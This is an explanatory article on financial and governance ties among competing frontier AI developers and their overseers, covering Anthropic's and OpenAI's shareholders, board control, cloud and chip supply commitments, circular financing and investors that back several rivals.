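# Shared Investors, Directors and Advisers Among Competing AI Developers and Their Overseers

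## What ties connect competing AI developers and their overseers?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power, but some own shares in a rival, many have investors in common, and some directors and advisers have served two competitors. Developers have similar ties to their overseers, the people and organisations whose task is to check them from outside. Overseers include regulators, government advisers, public AI safety institutes, auditors, and evaluators, which are outside organisations that test models or review a developer's safety claims.

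Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic following its stock market debut on 19 November 2026, as Lichtenberg reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Both also compete with Anthropic's Claude, Amazon with its Nova models and Google with Gemini. Their non-voting shares carry a claim on profits but no general vote. They also rent chips to Anthropic and resell Claude for a fee. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and that the resulting conflicts of interest are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

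### Kinds of tie

The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 11*, part of the merger guidelines the department issued with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2023, distinguishes two kinds of shareholding, cross-ownership and common ownership. Both usually involve a minority stake, a shareholding too small to give control on its own. The other ties are through people, fees and grants.

- A cross-holding (the guideline's "cross-ownership") is one company's ownership of part of a competitor. Google's stake in Anthropic is one.
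- Common ownership means that the same outside investor holds shares in two or more competitors. In 2023 the software company Salesforce had invested in both Anthropic and Cohere, another model developer, as Vipra and Korinek noted in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023).
- A shared director sits on the boards of two competitors. The legal term is interlocking directorate, and it also covers shared officers and agents of the same firm, such as two partners of one investment fund who each join a different developer's board.
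- A board observer may attend board meetings and see board papers but cannot vote. An investor might send one in place of a director.
- A paid adviser gives counsel for a fee or for shares. A former minister might advise two developers on regulation in the same year.
- An official's shareholding is a personal stake in a company that the official's work affects, for instance a White House adviser's shares in a chip maker that has invested in developers.
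- A former job ties an overseer to a past employer, as when an engineer leaves a developer for a government safety institute. Movement in either direction between an industry and its overseers goes by the name of the revolving door.
- A grant or contract to an evaluator makes a developer, or someone whose wealth depends on one, a source of the evaluator's income. A developer might pay for a test of its next model.

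Only the Google and Salesforce examples describe actual holdings; the rest are hypothetical. One company can fit several descriptions. Microsoft, for example, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with each other and with Microsoft's own AI products. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) cites public reports that put its investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion. Lichtenberg reports that Microsoft, already an investor in Anthropic, bought more shares in a private sale alongside the November 2026 debut.

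### Five ways a tie could matter

Profit is the simplest channel through which a stake in a rival can weaken competition. Suppose Google wins a contract that would have earned Anthropic $100 million in profit. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so it bears $13.4 million of that loss, and the win is worth less to it than to a rival with no stake. Economists express this as a profit weight, the value that a company's decision-makers put on a dollar of a rival's profit relative to a dollar of their own. It runs from 0 for pure rivals to 1 for companies that behave as if merged. The Department of Justice gives the example of a part-owner that decides against a new product feature because the feature would take customers from the company it partly owns. The partly owned company doesn't have to agree to this or even know about it. The effect also runs only one way, since Google's stake gives Anthropic's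 managers no reason to compete less hard against Google. Common ownership works less directly. An index fund sells no AI models itself, so its stakes affect competition only if the managers of the companies it owns take its other holdings into account.

Ties can also pass confidential information between companies. A part-owner that learns a rival's plans can copy them or act first, and the two companies can coordinate more easily. The Department of Justice adds that a company has less reason to try anything new if it expects to be copied immediately. FTC staff used the agency's power to compel answers to study three partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. They found that the agreements gave the cloud companies access to information that could include a developer's finances, its customers' usage and confidential work on chip design. In a passage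 of its prospectus that Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic similarly acknowledges that sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces give those companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". Because that information comes from the sales arrangements, Amazon and Google would still receive it if they sold all their shares.

Votes and vetoes are the most direct form of influence, and the cloud companies formally have little of either at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to go public, its strategic partners' shares carry no votes except where the law requires them. The seven co-founders' company holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic generally chooses the majority of the board. At other companies, an investor may have the right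 to appoint a director or approve budgets. The Department of Justice warns that even a non-voting stake can sometimes give its holder a chance to delay or discourage a competitive move.

Supply contracts give a different sort of leverage. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Lichtenberg's account of the prospectus. Cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Google can also tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. A supplier in that position has little need for a vote, because it could put other customers first when chips run short, which Anthropic lists among its risks. This kind of leverage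 doesn't depend on a shareholding. An announcement on the website of GIC, the Singaporean state investor, records that Anthropic has also signed up for chips in the Colossus data centres of SpaceX, which has its own AI division.

The last channel, bias in oversight, concerns judgement more than competition. An official who owns shares in a developer gains when a lenient decision raises the share price. An overseer who used to work for a developer may hope to return, or may just see problems as former colleagues do. An evaluator that relies on a developer for income, or for access to unreleased models, has a reason not to offend it. Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer's decisions shift towards the interests of those it oversees. The usual safeguard for an individual is recusal, or stepping aside from a decision in which one has an interest.

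Which channels are open depends on the tie:

| Tie | Profit incentives | Confidential information | Votes or vetoes | Supply leverage | Bias in oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-holding | Yes, for the owner | If the deal grants access | If the shares vote or carry approval rights | If the owner is also a supplier | No |
| Common ownership | If managers heed the investor's other holdings | Through the investor's contacts with each company | If the shares vote | If the investor is also a supplier | No |
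| Shared director | If the director owns shares in either company | Yes | Yes, on both boards | No | No |
| Board observer | Through the investor that sent the observer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Paid adviser | If the fee includes shares | Within the scope of the work | No | No | If the adviser also serves a government |
| Official's shareholding | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Former job | No | Whatever the person remembers | No | No | Yes, more so if the person kept shares |
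| Grant or contract to an evaluator | No | If the evaluator works for several developers | No | Yes, over the evaluator | Yes |

### Whether softer rivalry is a harm

Competition law assumes that rivalry is good for people. In the International Competition Network's *Non-Horizontal Mergers* (2024), competition authorities describe rivalry as the process that gives businesses a reason to cut prices, improve quality and innovate. On this view, a stake in Anthropic that makes Google less eager to win Anthropic's customers harms those customers to some degree.

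Many people who work on AI safety have the opposite worry, that developers compete too hard. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, sets out the reasoning. Testing and safety research take time and money, so a careful company may reach the market later than a careless one and lose any advantage of being first. Every developer might then prefer that all of them take more care, but none wants to be the only one that does. Economists call this a collective action problem. The argument requires at least a moderate advantage to being first, and the paper concedes that latecomers do better in many industries.

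Anthropic's position shows the same pressure. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of slowing the development of the most advanced models only weeks before the company filed to go public. Yet the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that Anthropic must succeed in using AI to speed up AI research or lose to its rivals.

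Shared ownership looks at first like a partial remedy. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make it easier for rivals to cooperate on safety:

- The developers trust one another.
- They stand to gain a lot together if all of them cooperate.
- A developer loses little if it cooperates and the others do not.
- A developer gains little by exploiting the others' restraint.
- All of them lose heavily if nobody cooperates.

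A company that owns part of a competitor shares in their joint gains and makes less profit from getting ahead of it, so a stake could plausibly help with two of the five.

But rivalry can also improve safety. Customers who can tell which product is safer will pay more for it, and a serious failure damages a company's reputation, so a developer can win business by being the most careful. An owner with money in both companies has less reason to fund this kind of competition too. How much this would reduce safety depends on what customers can observe, and Askell and colleagues expected them to observe little, because even experts struggle to explain what a neural network does.

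The same tie might therefore slow a race or weaken the competition to be safest. It might also do neither, because a stake may be too small relative to the potential gains from winning to affect anyone's plans, and a tie between Google and Anthropic gives neither of them a reason to compete less hard with OpenAI or Meta. A slower developer is not automatically safer, since the extra months help only if the company uses them for safety work.

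Vipra and Korinek found a similar tension when they studied markets with very few developers. With less pressure to release quickly, developers might take better account of safety risks. But concentration could also bring monopoly distortions, more regulatory capture, and an economy that depends on a handful of models with the same weaknesses. Vipra and Korinek concluded that regulators must enforce quality and safety standards where market discipline is weak. Ties to overseers therefore belong in the same inquiry as ties among developers, because if common owners do reduce rivalry, the public has to rely more on whoever checks the companies. Those checks were still limited in February 2026, when the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described most efforts to manage AI risks as voluntary.

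### What a documented tie proves

Documented ties are not evidence of misconduct, and most have an ordinary explanation. The high cost of computing explains the cloud companies' stakes, because those companies had both the money and the chips that developers needed. In an April 2024 interview that the FTC staff cite, Amodei said that training a then-current model cost close to $1 billion, and he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. The staff also state that they did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

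Disclosures can mislead because they reveal the ties of authors who follow the rules, while an author with something to hide would leave such ties out. Vipra and Korinek's paper opens with a notice that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon give money to its publisher, the Brookings Institution, and that no donation influenced the findings. The paper recommends limits on vertical integration and utility-style regulation of the leading developers. These recommendations are evidence against the donors having bought the result, though nobody can know what Vipra and Korinek would have written without the donations. Bengio and colleagues also name Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the reviewers of their report, and say that the writers had full discretion over its content.

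The absence of misconduct also doesn't show that a tie is harmless. If a company competes less hard because it owns shares in a rival, its customers may pay more, even though it has broken no promise and may intend no harm.

Three grades of evidence keep these matters apart:

1. Tie disclosed: a company filing, an ethics form or a credible report establishes that the tie exists. A contractual right to information or consultation belongs here until someone uses it.
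2. Influence shown: there is evidence that someone acted on the tie. An investor's email asking a developer to drop a product would count, as would an official's part in a decision about a company whose shares the official owns.
3. Outcome changed: a comparison indicates that a price, a release date, a safety budget or a regulator's finding differs from what it would have been without the tie.

A case can reach the third grade without the second. For example, a statistical study might find higher prices where rivals have the same owners, without showing who did what. An investor can also press hard and fail, which shows influence at work but no change in the outcome. An allegation has no grade until evidence supports it. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry into the cloud partnerships as its chair, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had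 worried regulators, a remark Lichtenberg quotes. This is an expert's view of a risk, and Anthropic's prospectus lists things that may happen, so neither moves the Amazon and Google stakes past the first grade.

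## Which technology companies own parts of rival AI developers?

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google owns part of Anthropic, and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, owns part of OpenAI. Microsoft, Amazon and Google compete with the developers they have invested in, while Nvidia mainly supplies chips.

The ownership figures for Anthropic are more reliable than those for OpenAI. Anthropic had to disclose its large shareholders when it went public, and the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) worked through the holdings in the final prospectus in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*. Estimates of who owns OpenAI depend on its investors' accounts and on outsiders' calculations, such as those by the technology columnist Siegler (2026) in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*.

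The table leaves out stakes in xAI, Mistral and newer laboratories, and any that SpaceX holds, which doesn't mean that none exist.

| Holder | Share of OpenAI | Share of Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% in March 2026 (secondary account of Microsoft's filing); about 23% after the 2026 funding round (press estimate) | 0.09% bought in November (prospectus), plus an earlier stake of unknown size (company statement) |
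| Amazon | 1.8% for its first $15 billion, 5.9% if it pays all $50 billion (press estimate, March 2026) | 14.6%, or 23.6% if all its notes convert (prospectus) |
| Google | None identified | 13.4% (prospectus) |
| Nvidia | About 4% (press estimate, March 2026) | At least 0.91% (prospectus) |
| SoftBank | About 13% in October 2026 (company accounts) | None identified |
| AMD | Not researched | At least 0.23% (prospectus) |
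| Votes and board seats | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the board | Class N shares carry no general vote and elect no directors |

### The suppliers that own Anthropic shares

Amazon's and Google's percentage stakes in Anthropic shrank slightly the day after trading began. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the underwriters, the banks that handled the sale, had bought all 147 million extra shares available to them. Amazon owns 14.5% of the new total of about 13.4 billion shares, and Google owns 13.3%.

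Besides its shares in Anthropic, Amazon has convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for more shares. The notes have a face value of $6.2 billion. Their terms, set years ago, fixed the number of shares at 1.84 billion, or about $3.37 each. At the offering price of $83, those shares would be worth $152.8 billion. Amazon received 293 million of them by converting some of the notes when Anthropic went public. Converting the rest would give it another 1.55 billion shares and bring its stake to 23.6%.

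According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon can convert its Anthropic notes into shares only while its stake stays within a 12% limit, which it chose not to waive. The remaining notes convert at the end of any quarter in which there is room under the limit, or Anthropic repays them in cash when they fall due.

Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic appears to exceed the 12% cap, but the contract may measure ownership against a larger share count than the prospectus does. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be 12% of about 16.1 billion. Cape Fear Advisors counts 18.1 billion by including staff options, unconverted notes and any other shares Anthropic may yet have to issue.

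The cap limits how many shares Amazon can hold at one time more than it limits its gains when Anthropic prospers. The unconverted notes rise and fall in value with the shares, and Amazon can sell shares to make room for more conversions. Its financial exposure is therefore nearer to 23.6% than to 14.6%, provided it can convert the notes before they fall due.

Fortune (2026) reports that Google's contract limits it to 15% of Anthropic. According to Lichtenberg, Google had invested about $23 billion before the stock market debut, and Amazon had invested about $18 billion.

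Google then spent another $10 billion in a private placement, a sale to selected investors that closed alongside the public offering. Seven of Anthropic's suppliers took part and paid $26 billion in total, at the same $83 a share as the public:

- Google and Nvidia paid $10 billion each.
- AMD, which makes chips that compete with Nvidia's, paid $2.5 billion.
- Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft paid $1 billion each. Broadcom leases computing equipment to Anthropic, and Micron makes memory chips.
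- TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, paid $500 million.

These purchases came to only 2.37% of Anthropic, but Nvidia's and Microsoft's total stakes are uncertain. In late 2025 Nvidia committed $10 billion to Anthropic and Microsoft committed $5 billion. In March 2026 Siegler counted both sums as invested and estimated the stakes at 2.6% and 1.3%. Cape Fear Advisors infers that Nvidia met its commitment only through the November placement. If so, Nvidia paid a much higher price per share and owns just 0.91%. The size of Microsoft's earlier stake is unknown, though Microsoft (2026) recorded a $3.2 billion gain on it in the quarter ending in June.

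### Who elects Anthropic's board

None of these suppliers can choose a director through its Class N shares. Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which divide votes and profits in an unusual way. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus, defines them as follows:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
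| A | The public, among others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters only | No |
| F (one share) | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

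The founders' company holds a majority of the general vote, but that vote fills only three of the board's seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, though Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that one of those seats needs an additional approval.

Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The founders' share of the vote doesn't depend on their wealth. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, but the single Class F share will still carry 50.1% of the vote.

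Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains when the founders' control lapses. If most of them can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain at Anthropic for 90 days. The trust has no expiry date, and its trustees appoint their own successors. In November 2026 it had one vacancy and four trustees, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve.

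Amazon and Google could not gain votes by buying more Class N stock, but a buyer unconnected with them could, because a Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when such a buyer acquires it. While the Class F share exists, however, these conversions would only divide the public's 49.9% of the vote among more shares.

### OpenAI's shareholders

OpenAI also separates ownership from control, but through a non-profit. It restructured in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. Anthropic has the same legal form. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) gives the OpenAI Foundation's share as 26% and Microsoft's as 27%. The foundation appoints the board even though Microsoft's stake is larger.

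Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has probably fallen below the 27% given in a bubbles.town account of Microsoft's filing for the quarter to 31 March 2026. That figure treats everything that can convert into shares as if it had already converted. OpenAI's 2026 funding round raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, so its investors were due about 14.3% of the company, leaving 85.7% for everyone else. If Microsoft bought nothing in the round, its 27% stake would fall to 23.1%.

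Siegler made nearly the same calculation in March and also reached 23%. The two figures may be for different dates, since SoftBank paid for its new shares in three instalments, all after 31 March. Unless Microsoft has bought more shares, 23% is the better guess for late 2026.

According to the same account, Microsoft has committed $13 billion in total funding, of which it had paid $11.8 billion by the end of March. Microsoft records OpenAI under the equity method, so it includes a share of OpenAI's profits and losses in its own accounts. US accounting rules generally apply this method when an investor can exercise significant influence, which they presume when it holds about 20% or more of the voting stock. Because that presumption is based on the size of the holding, Microsoft's use of the method isn't evidence that it has changed any decision at OpenAI.

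Three other companies put large sums into the 2026 round:

- Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, but only $15 billion of it up front. The other $35 billion depends on conditions, which may include a stock market listing. Siegler puts the first payment at 1.8% of OpenAI and the full sum at 5.9%.
- Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion. With shares from an earlier round, that gives it roughly 4%.
- SoftBank invested $30 billion in equal parts on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, according to a Chinese business news report, 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). This brought its total to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%. It borrowed the money for the last instalment by selling bonds.

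By these estimates, Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia own or have been promised 46% of OpenAI. Without Amazon's conditional $35 billion, their combined share is about 42%.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI also complicates its position at Anthropic. Until 2026, Amazon had a large stake in one developer that competed with its own models. It now gains from the success of two, which also compete with each other. Microsoft is in a similar position, but it owns a large part of OpenAI and a small part of Anthropic.

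### What comes with the money

Anthropic has promised to spend far more with Google and Amazon than they have invested in it. Google has invested about $33 billion, including the placement, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with it. Amazon has invested about $18 billion, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with it. Cape Fear Advisors cites two more contracts from the prospectus, under which Anthropic owes Microsoft at least $47.2 billion by June 2033 and owes Broadcom about $125.2 billion in rent over five years. The suppliers must pay to build and run the equipment out of this revenue.

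Zinner reports that Anthropic had commitments totaling roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic orders capacity well before it expects to use it, so it would still owe much of this money if demand for Claude fell short of its forecast.

The cloud companies' resale business has also grown quickly. Their marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue has quadrupled since 2023, when it was 11%. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's fees to these sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year.

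Some of the investment depends on how well Anthropic does or how much equipment it takes:

- Google committed up to $40 billion in April 2026. It paid $10 billion at once and made the other $30 billion conditional on milestones. By November $20 billion of that was still available, and Google's purchase in the placement reduced it to $10 billion.
- AMD promised in July to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic shares as Anthropic received and installed its chips. The $2.5 billion that it paid in the placement counts towards this promise.
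- Amazon's funding depends on units of computing capacity.

Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out the revenue targets in Google's contract and the capacity units in Amazon's, so outsiders can see that the conditions exist but not how demanding they are. A difficult revenue target could give Anthropic a reason to launch a product sooner, while one it would have met anyway puts no pressure on it.

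The placement relaxed some of these conditions. Google and AMD together paid $12.5 billion earlier than they had promised, and Zinner points out that Anthropic no longer has to meet any milestone to receive it.

OpenAI has a similar relationship with Microsoft and has contracted to buy $250 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Prior (2026) reports from Microsoft's annual filing that its commercial arrangements with OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, including a share of OpenAI's revenue. That is about twice as much as Microsoft had ever invested in OpenAI, although Microsoft did not disclose how much was profit. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6 billion in unpaid bills at the end of June.

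### Circular financing

When a supplier invests in its own customer, some of the money may come back as orders, which critics call circular financing. Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for shares in a developer, and the developer spends the $10 billion on chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue, although the cash was originally its own. In effect, it has swapped chips for shares. The trade is fair if the developer eventually earns enough to justify the share price. Otherwise, the chip maker gave up its chips for too little, and its sales made demand look stronger than it was.

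Nvidia is the largest example. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*). That total doesn't include the Anthropic placement, which came later. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed". If spending on AI fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips and its shares in its customers would lose value.

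Nvidia's size limits how much of its growth this can explain. Its revenue was $115.8 billion in the last three of those nine months alone. Even if every dollar invested had returned as an order, customers would still have needed other money for most of their purchases over the nine months.

Besides buying shares in its customers, Nvidia had guaranteed $118 billion of other companies' debts and obligations, including $105 billion for one data centre project in Ohio that will use its equipment. It had promised another $32 billion to smaller cloud companies that buy its chips and rent them out. A guarantee costs nothing unless the borrower fails to pay, but it can help a customer borrow money to spend on Nvidia's chips.

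Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, explained the spending differently, telling analysts that the company's suppliers were building as fast as they could and might need capital to continue. Nvidia will also help finance some customers' data centres, but Kress said it first examines the customer's strength and plans.

Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic is more literally circular, because Broadcom's loans can only be used to pay Broadcom's own equipment rent. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a quarterly fee for leased equipment. Under an agreement worth up to $42 billion, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note, a formal promise to pay later, instead of cash. According to Rijo's account of the contract, the notes normally carry 9% annual interest, added to the debt each quarter, so a deferred $1 billion fee would grow to about $1.09 billion after a year. New notes carry 13%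 during what the contract calls a breach period.

Since the placement, Broadcom has been Anthropic's landlord, potential lender and shareholder. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Broadcom could lose rent, loan repayments and the value of its shares at the same time, so it would have a strong interest in keeping Anthropic in business. It could also enforce its contractual rights if Anthropic did not pay its rent.

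### Hedge or source of capital

Siegler calls the technology companies' stakes "clear hedges" on their own AI work. If customers switch from Amazon's Nova models to Claude, Amazon loses sales but benefits as a shareholder in Anthropic and a supplier to it. Amazon recorded gains of $62.9 billion on its private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic, and Google's parent company has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its Anthropic stake.

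Siegler also believes that the companies stay below a controlling stake only because anything larger would raise concerns. The 12% and 15% caps are consistent with that, but they don't show who wanted them. Anthropic had its own reasons to limit any one supplier's stake.

In a passage of its prospectus that Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic says that its cloud suppliers might put other customers ahead of it, including "competitors in which they have invested". Amazon and Microsoft each supply Anthropic and own part of OpenAI. Anthropic also warns in the passage that what the cloud companies learn about its operations could help them compete with it. Zinner notes, however, that the suppliers' contractual rights do not show that any of them has pressured Anthropic.

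The argument for these stakes is that they help AI developers pay for computing power without giving up control. Anthropic's share structure supports the point about control, since Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of the company but elect none of its directors. Lichtenberg compares the arrangement to Microsoft's 1997 rescue of Apple, then a struggling rival.

Anthropic's need for capital was clearer when it was small. By October 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, by Mowshowitz's reckoning, and it was bringing in more cash than it spent. The public offering then raised about $93 billion before fees, more than three times the $26 billion from the suppliers' placement. Google and AMD had already promised $12.5 billion of that $26 billion, and if Cape Fear Advisors is right about Nvidia's earlier commitment, only $3.5 billion was new.

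Anthropic's cash still covers only a fraction of its $900 billion in commitments, so it will need far more revenue or more investors. But it can now raise very large sums from investors who don't sell it chips or compete with it, so the original justification for the stakes is a weaker reason for suppliers to buy more.

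## Which investment funds back several rival developers?

The investors in OpenAI and Anthropic are mainly investment funds, which neither sell the companies chips nor compete with them. At least 95 investors have put money into both companies. Until recently, venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies, tried to avoid such common ownership.

### The norm against funding competitors

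Venture capital firms used to back one company in each new field and avoid its rivals. The norm made sense because a firm bought a large stake in each company it funded, advised it and usually took a seat on its board. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*, a reprint of a New York Times article from September 2026, gives two examples. Accel Partners owned 11.4% of Facebook when it went public in 2012, and Benchmark owned 11% of Uber in 2019. Each had a partner on the company's board.

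An investor in that position learns about unreleased products, prices and finances. If it also backed a competitor, the founders would have to trust it to keep their plans secret. Its advice would also be suspect, since a price cut that helped one company might take customers from the other. If both companies wanted to hire the same researcher, the investor could help only one of them. Hu, Tong and Cai (2024) point out in *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* that firms also had their reputations to protect.

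The norm against backing rivals was always weaker for late-stage investors, which tend to spread their investments. By October 2024, the asset manager Fidelity had invested in both OpenAI and xAI. Among venture firms, Sound Ventures was one of the first to back both OpenAI and Anthropic. It had already invested in OpenAI when Anthropic's executives pitched to it in about 2023, so it asked both chief executives for permission, a person familiar with the matter told the Times.

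By 2026, some of the best-known investment firms were backing both OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reported in February that Sequoia Capital and Altimeter Capital were expected to join Anthropic's latest funding round. Sequoia had backed OpenAI since 2021, and Altimeter had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever.

The developers' need for money explains much of the change. Facebook raised $2.4 billion before it went public, and Uber raised about $20 billion. By September 2026 Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion and OpenAI more than $180 billion, far more than the traditional venture firms could supply. Investors had their own motive. Karan Mehandru of Madrona Venture Group told the Times that they did not want to admit "We missed both".

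Larger sums also weakened one reason for the norm, because even a very large investment now buys only a small part of a developer. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and OpenAI share at least 95 investors* (2026), a summary of the Times article, gives 1% as the low end of the stakes held by Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and ICONIQ. At Anthropic's market value of $1.58 trillion on 3 December, a 1% stake would be worth almost $16 billion. Its owner would have a lot of money at risk but much less influence than Accel had at Facebook.

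### How many investors overlap

WIRED and The Times have both used data from PitchBook, which tracks private investment, to count the investors that OpenAI and Anthropic share. WIRED found about 90 in June 2026, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, making up almost 42% of OpenAI's investors and nearly a third of Anthropic's. The Times counted at least 95 in September, out of roughly 230 investors in OpenAI and 300 in Anthropic, which gives almost the same proportions.

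The WIRED and Times counts come from the same database, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the database is right. WIRED counted venture firms and other money managers, while the Times counted "investors", which could include technology companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. The difference between the counts therefore doesn't mean that five more investors began backing rival developers during the summer.

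About 30 of the shared investors WIRED counted were private equity firms, hedge funds or wealth managers, which often hold competing companies. The other 60 or so, about two-thirds of the total, were venture firms and angel investors (individuals who put their own money into young companies). These kinds of investor used to back only one of several rivals. Many of the shared investors had also put money into xAI, which SpaceX bought in 2026.

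The true number may be higher, because private investments are hard to track. But some of the investors on PitchBook's lists bought their shares from employees or earlier investors and may have had little contact with the developer.

The most serious gap in these counts is that they omit the size of each stake. Suppose one fund owns 5% of Anthropic and 0.1% of OpenAI, and Anthropic takes business from OpenAI that would be worth $1 billion in profit to either company. The fund gains $50 million and loses $1 million, so it still wants Anthropic to compete hard. A fund that owned 1% of each would gain and lose $10 million, and would have no reason to care who won. Each fund would count as one shared investor. The counts also leave out any rights that came with the shares, such as a board seat, access to confidential reports or a veto over certain decisions.

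### Types of shared investor

- Venture firms in both OpenAI and Anthropic include Sequoia, Founders Fund, Greylock and Redpoint Ventures.
- Coatue and Altimeter, which also invest in both, are closer to hedge funds. Investors of this kind buy into companies that are already large, and many trade listed shares as well.
- Asset managers invest the savings of the public and of pension funds. Fidelity, besides its investment in xAI, took part in OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024, as S&P Global (2024) recorded.
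- Sovereign funds invest a state's money. MGX, from Abu Dhabi, joined the same OpenAI round. The Times lists Middle Eastern sovereign funds among Anthropic's investors without naming them, so its account doesn't establish that any one of them owns both.

A few prominent firms still back only OpenAI or only Anthropic. NDTV names Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital as backers of OpenAI, and Menlo Ventures and General Catalyst as backers of Anthropic. To invest larger sums, Menlo set up a special purpose vehicle in 2024, a fund created for a single investment. It pooled money from many smaller investors and put $750 million into Anthropic under Menlo's control. Thrive did something similar for OpenAI. Such a vehicle can hide some overlap between the two companies' investors, because a person who invests in Anthropic through Menlo may own OpenAI shares through someone else.

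### OpenAI's terms for investors in rivals

OpenAI tried to limit the overlap during its October 2024 round. Hu and colleagues' sources said it asked investors not to fund five companies: Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence (the laboratory started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever), the search company Perplexity and the workplace software company Glean. The request didn't cover existing investments. One person who described it to Kate Clark, for The Information's *Will OpenAI’s Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?*, said it was not a contractual obligation and carried no punishment. An investor who had put a significant sum into the round told Clark that OpenAI's objection alone would not stop them from backing a rival.

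In a lawsuit, Elon Musk and xAI alleged that the request was a "fund no competitors" edict from OpenAI and Microsoft, and that it amounted to a group boycott, an agreement among companies to cut a competitor off from something it needs. Their complaint was almost the reverse of the usual worry about common ownership, because xAI wanted access to investors who also owned part of its competitor.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denying under oath that anyone had to give up investing in rivals to join the funding round. He said the condition applied only to certain investors who were to have ongoing access to OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI would end that access if they made "non-passive investments" in a competitor. The quoted passage doesn't define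 "non-passive", but the term usually implies some involvement in a company beyond owning its shares.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that experienced investors give better advice when they can see a company's private plans, but that sharing this information could harm competition if those investors were also closely involved with a rival. OpenAI has made the old venture norm a contract term. An investor can fund both OpenAI and a competitor, but it loses access to OpenAI's private information if it takes an active role at the competitor.

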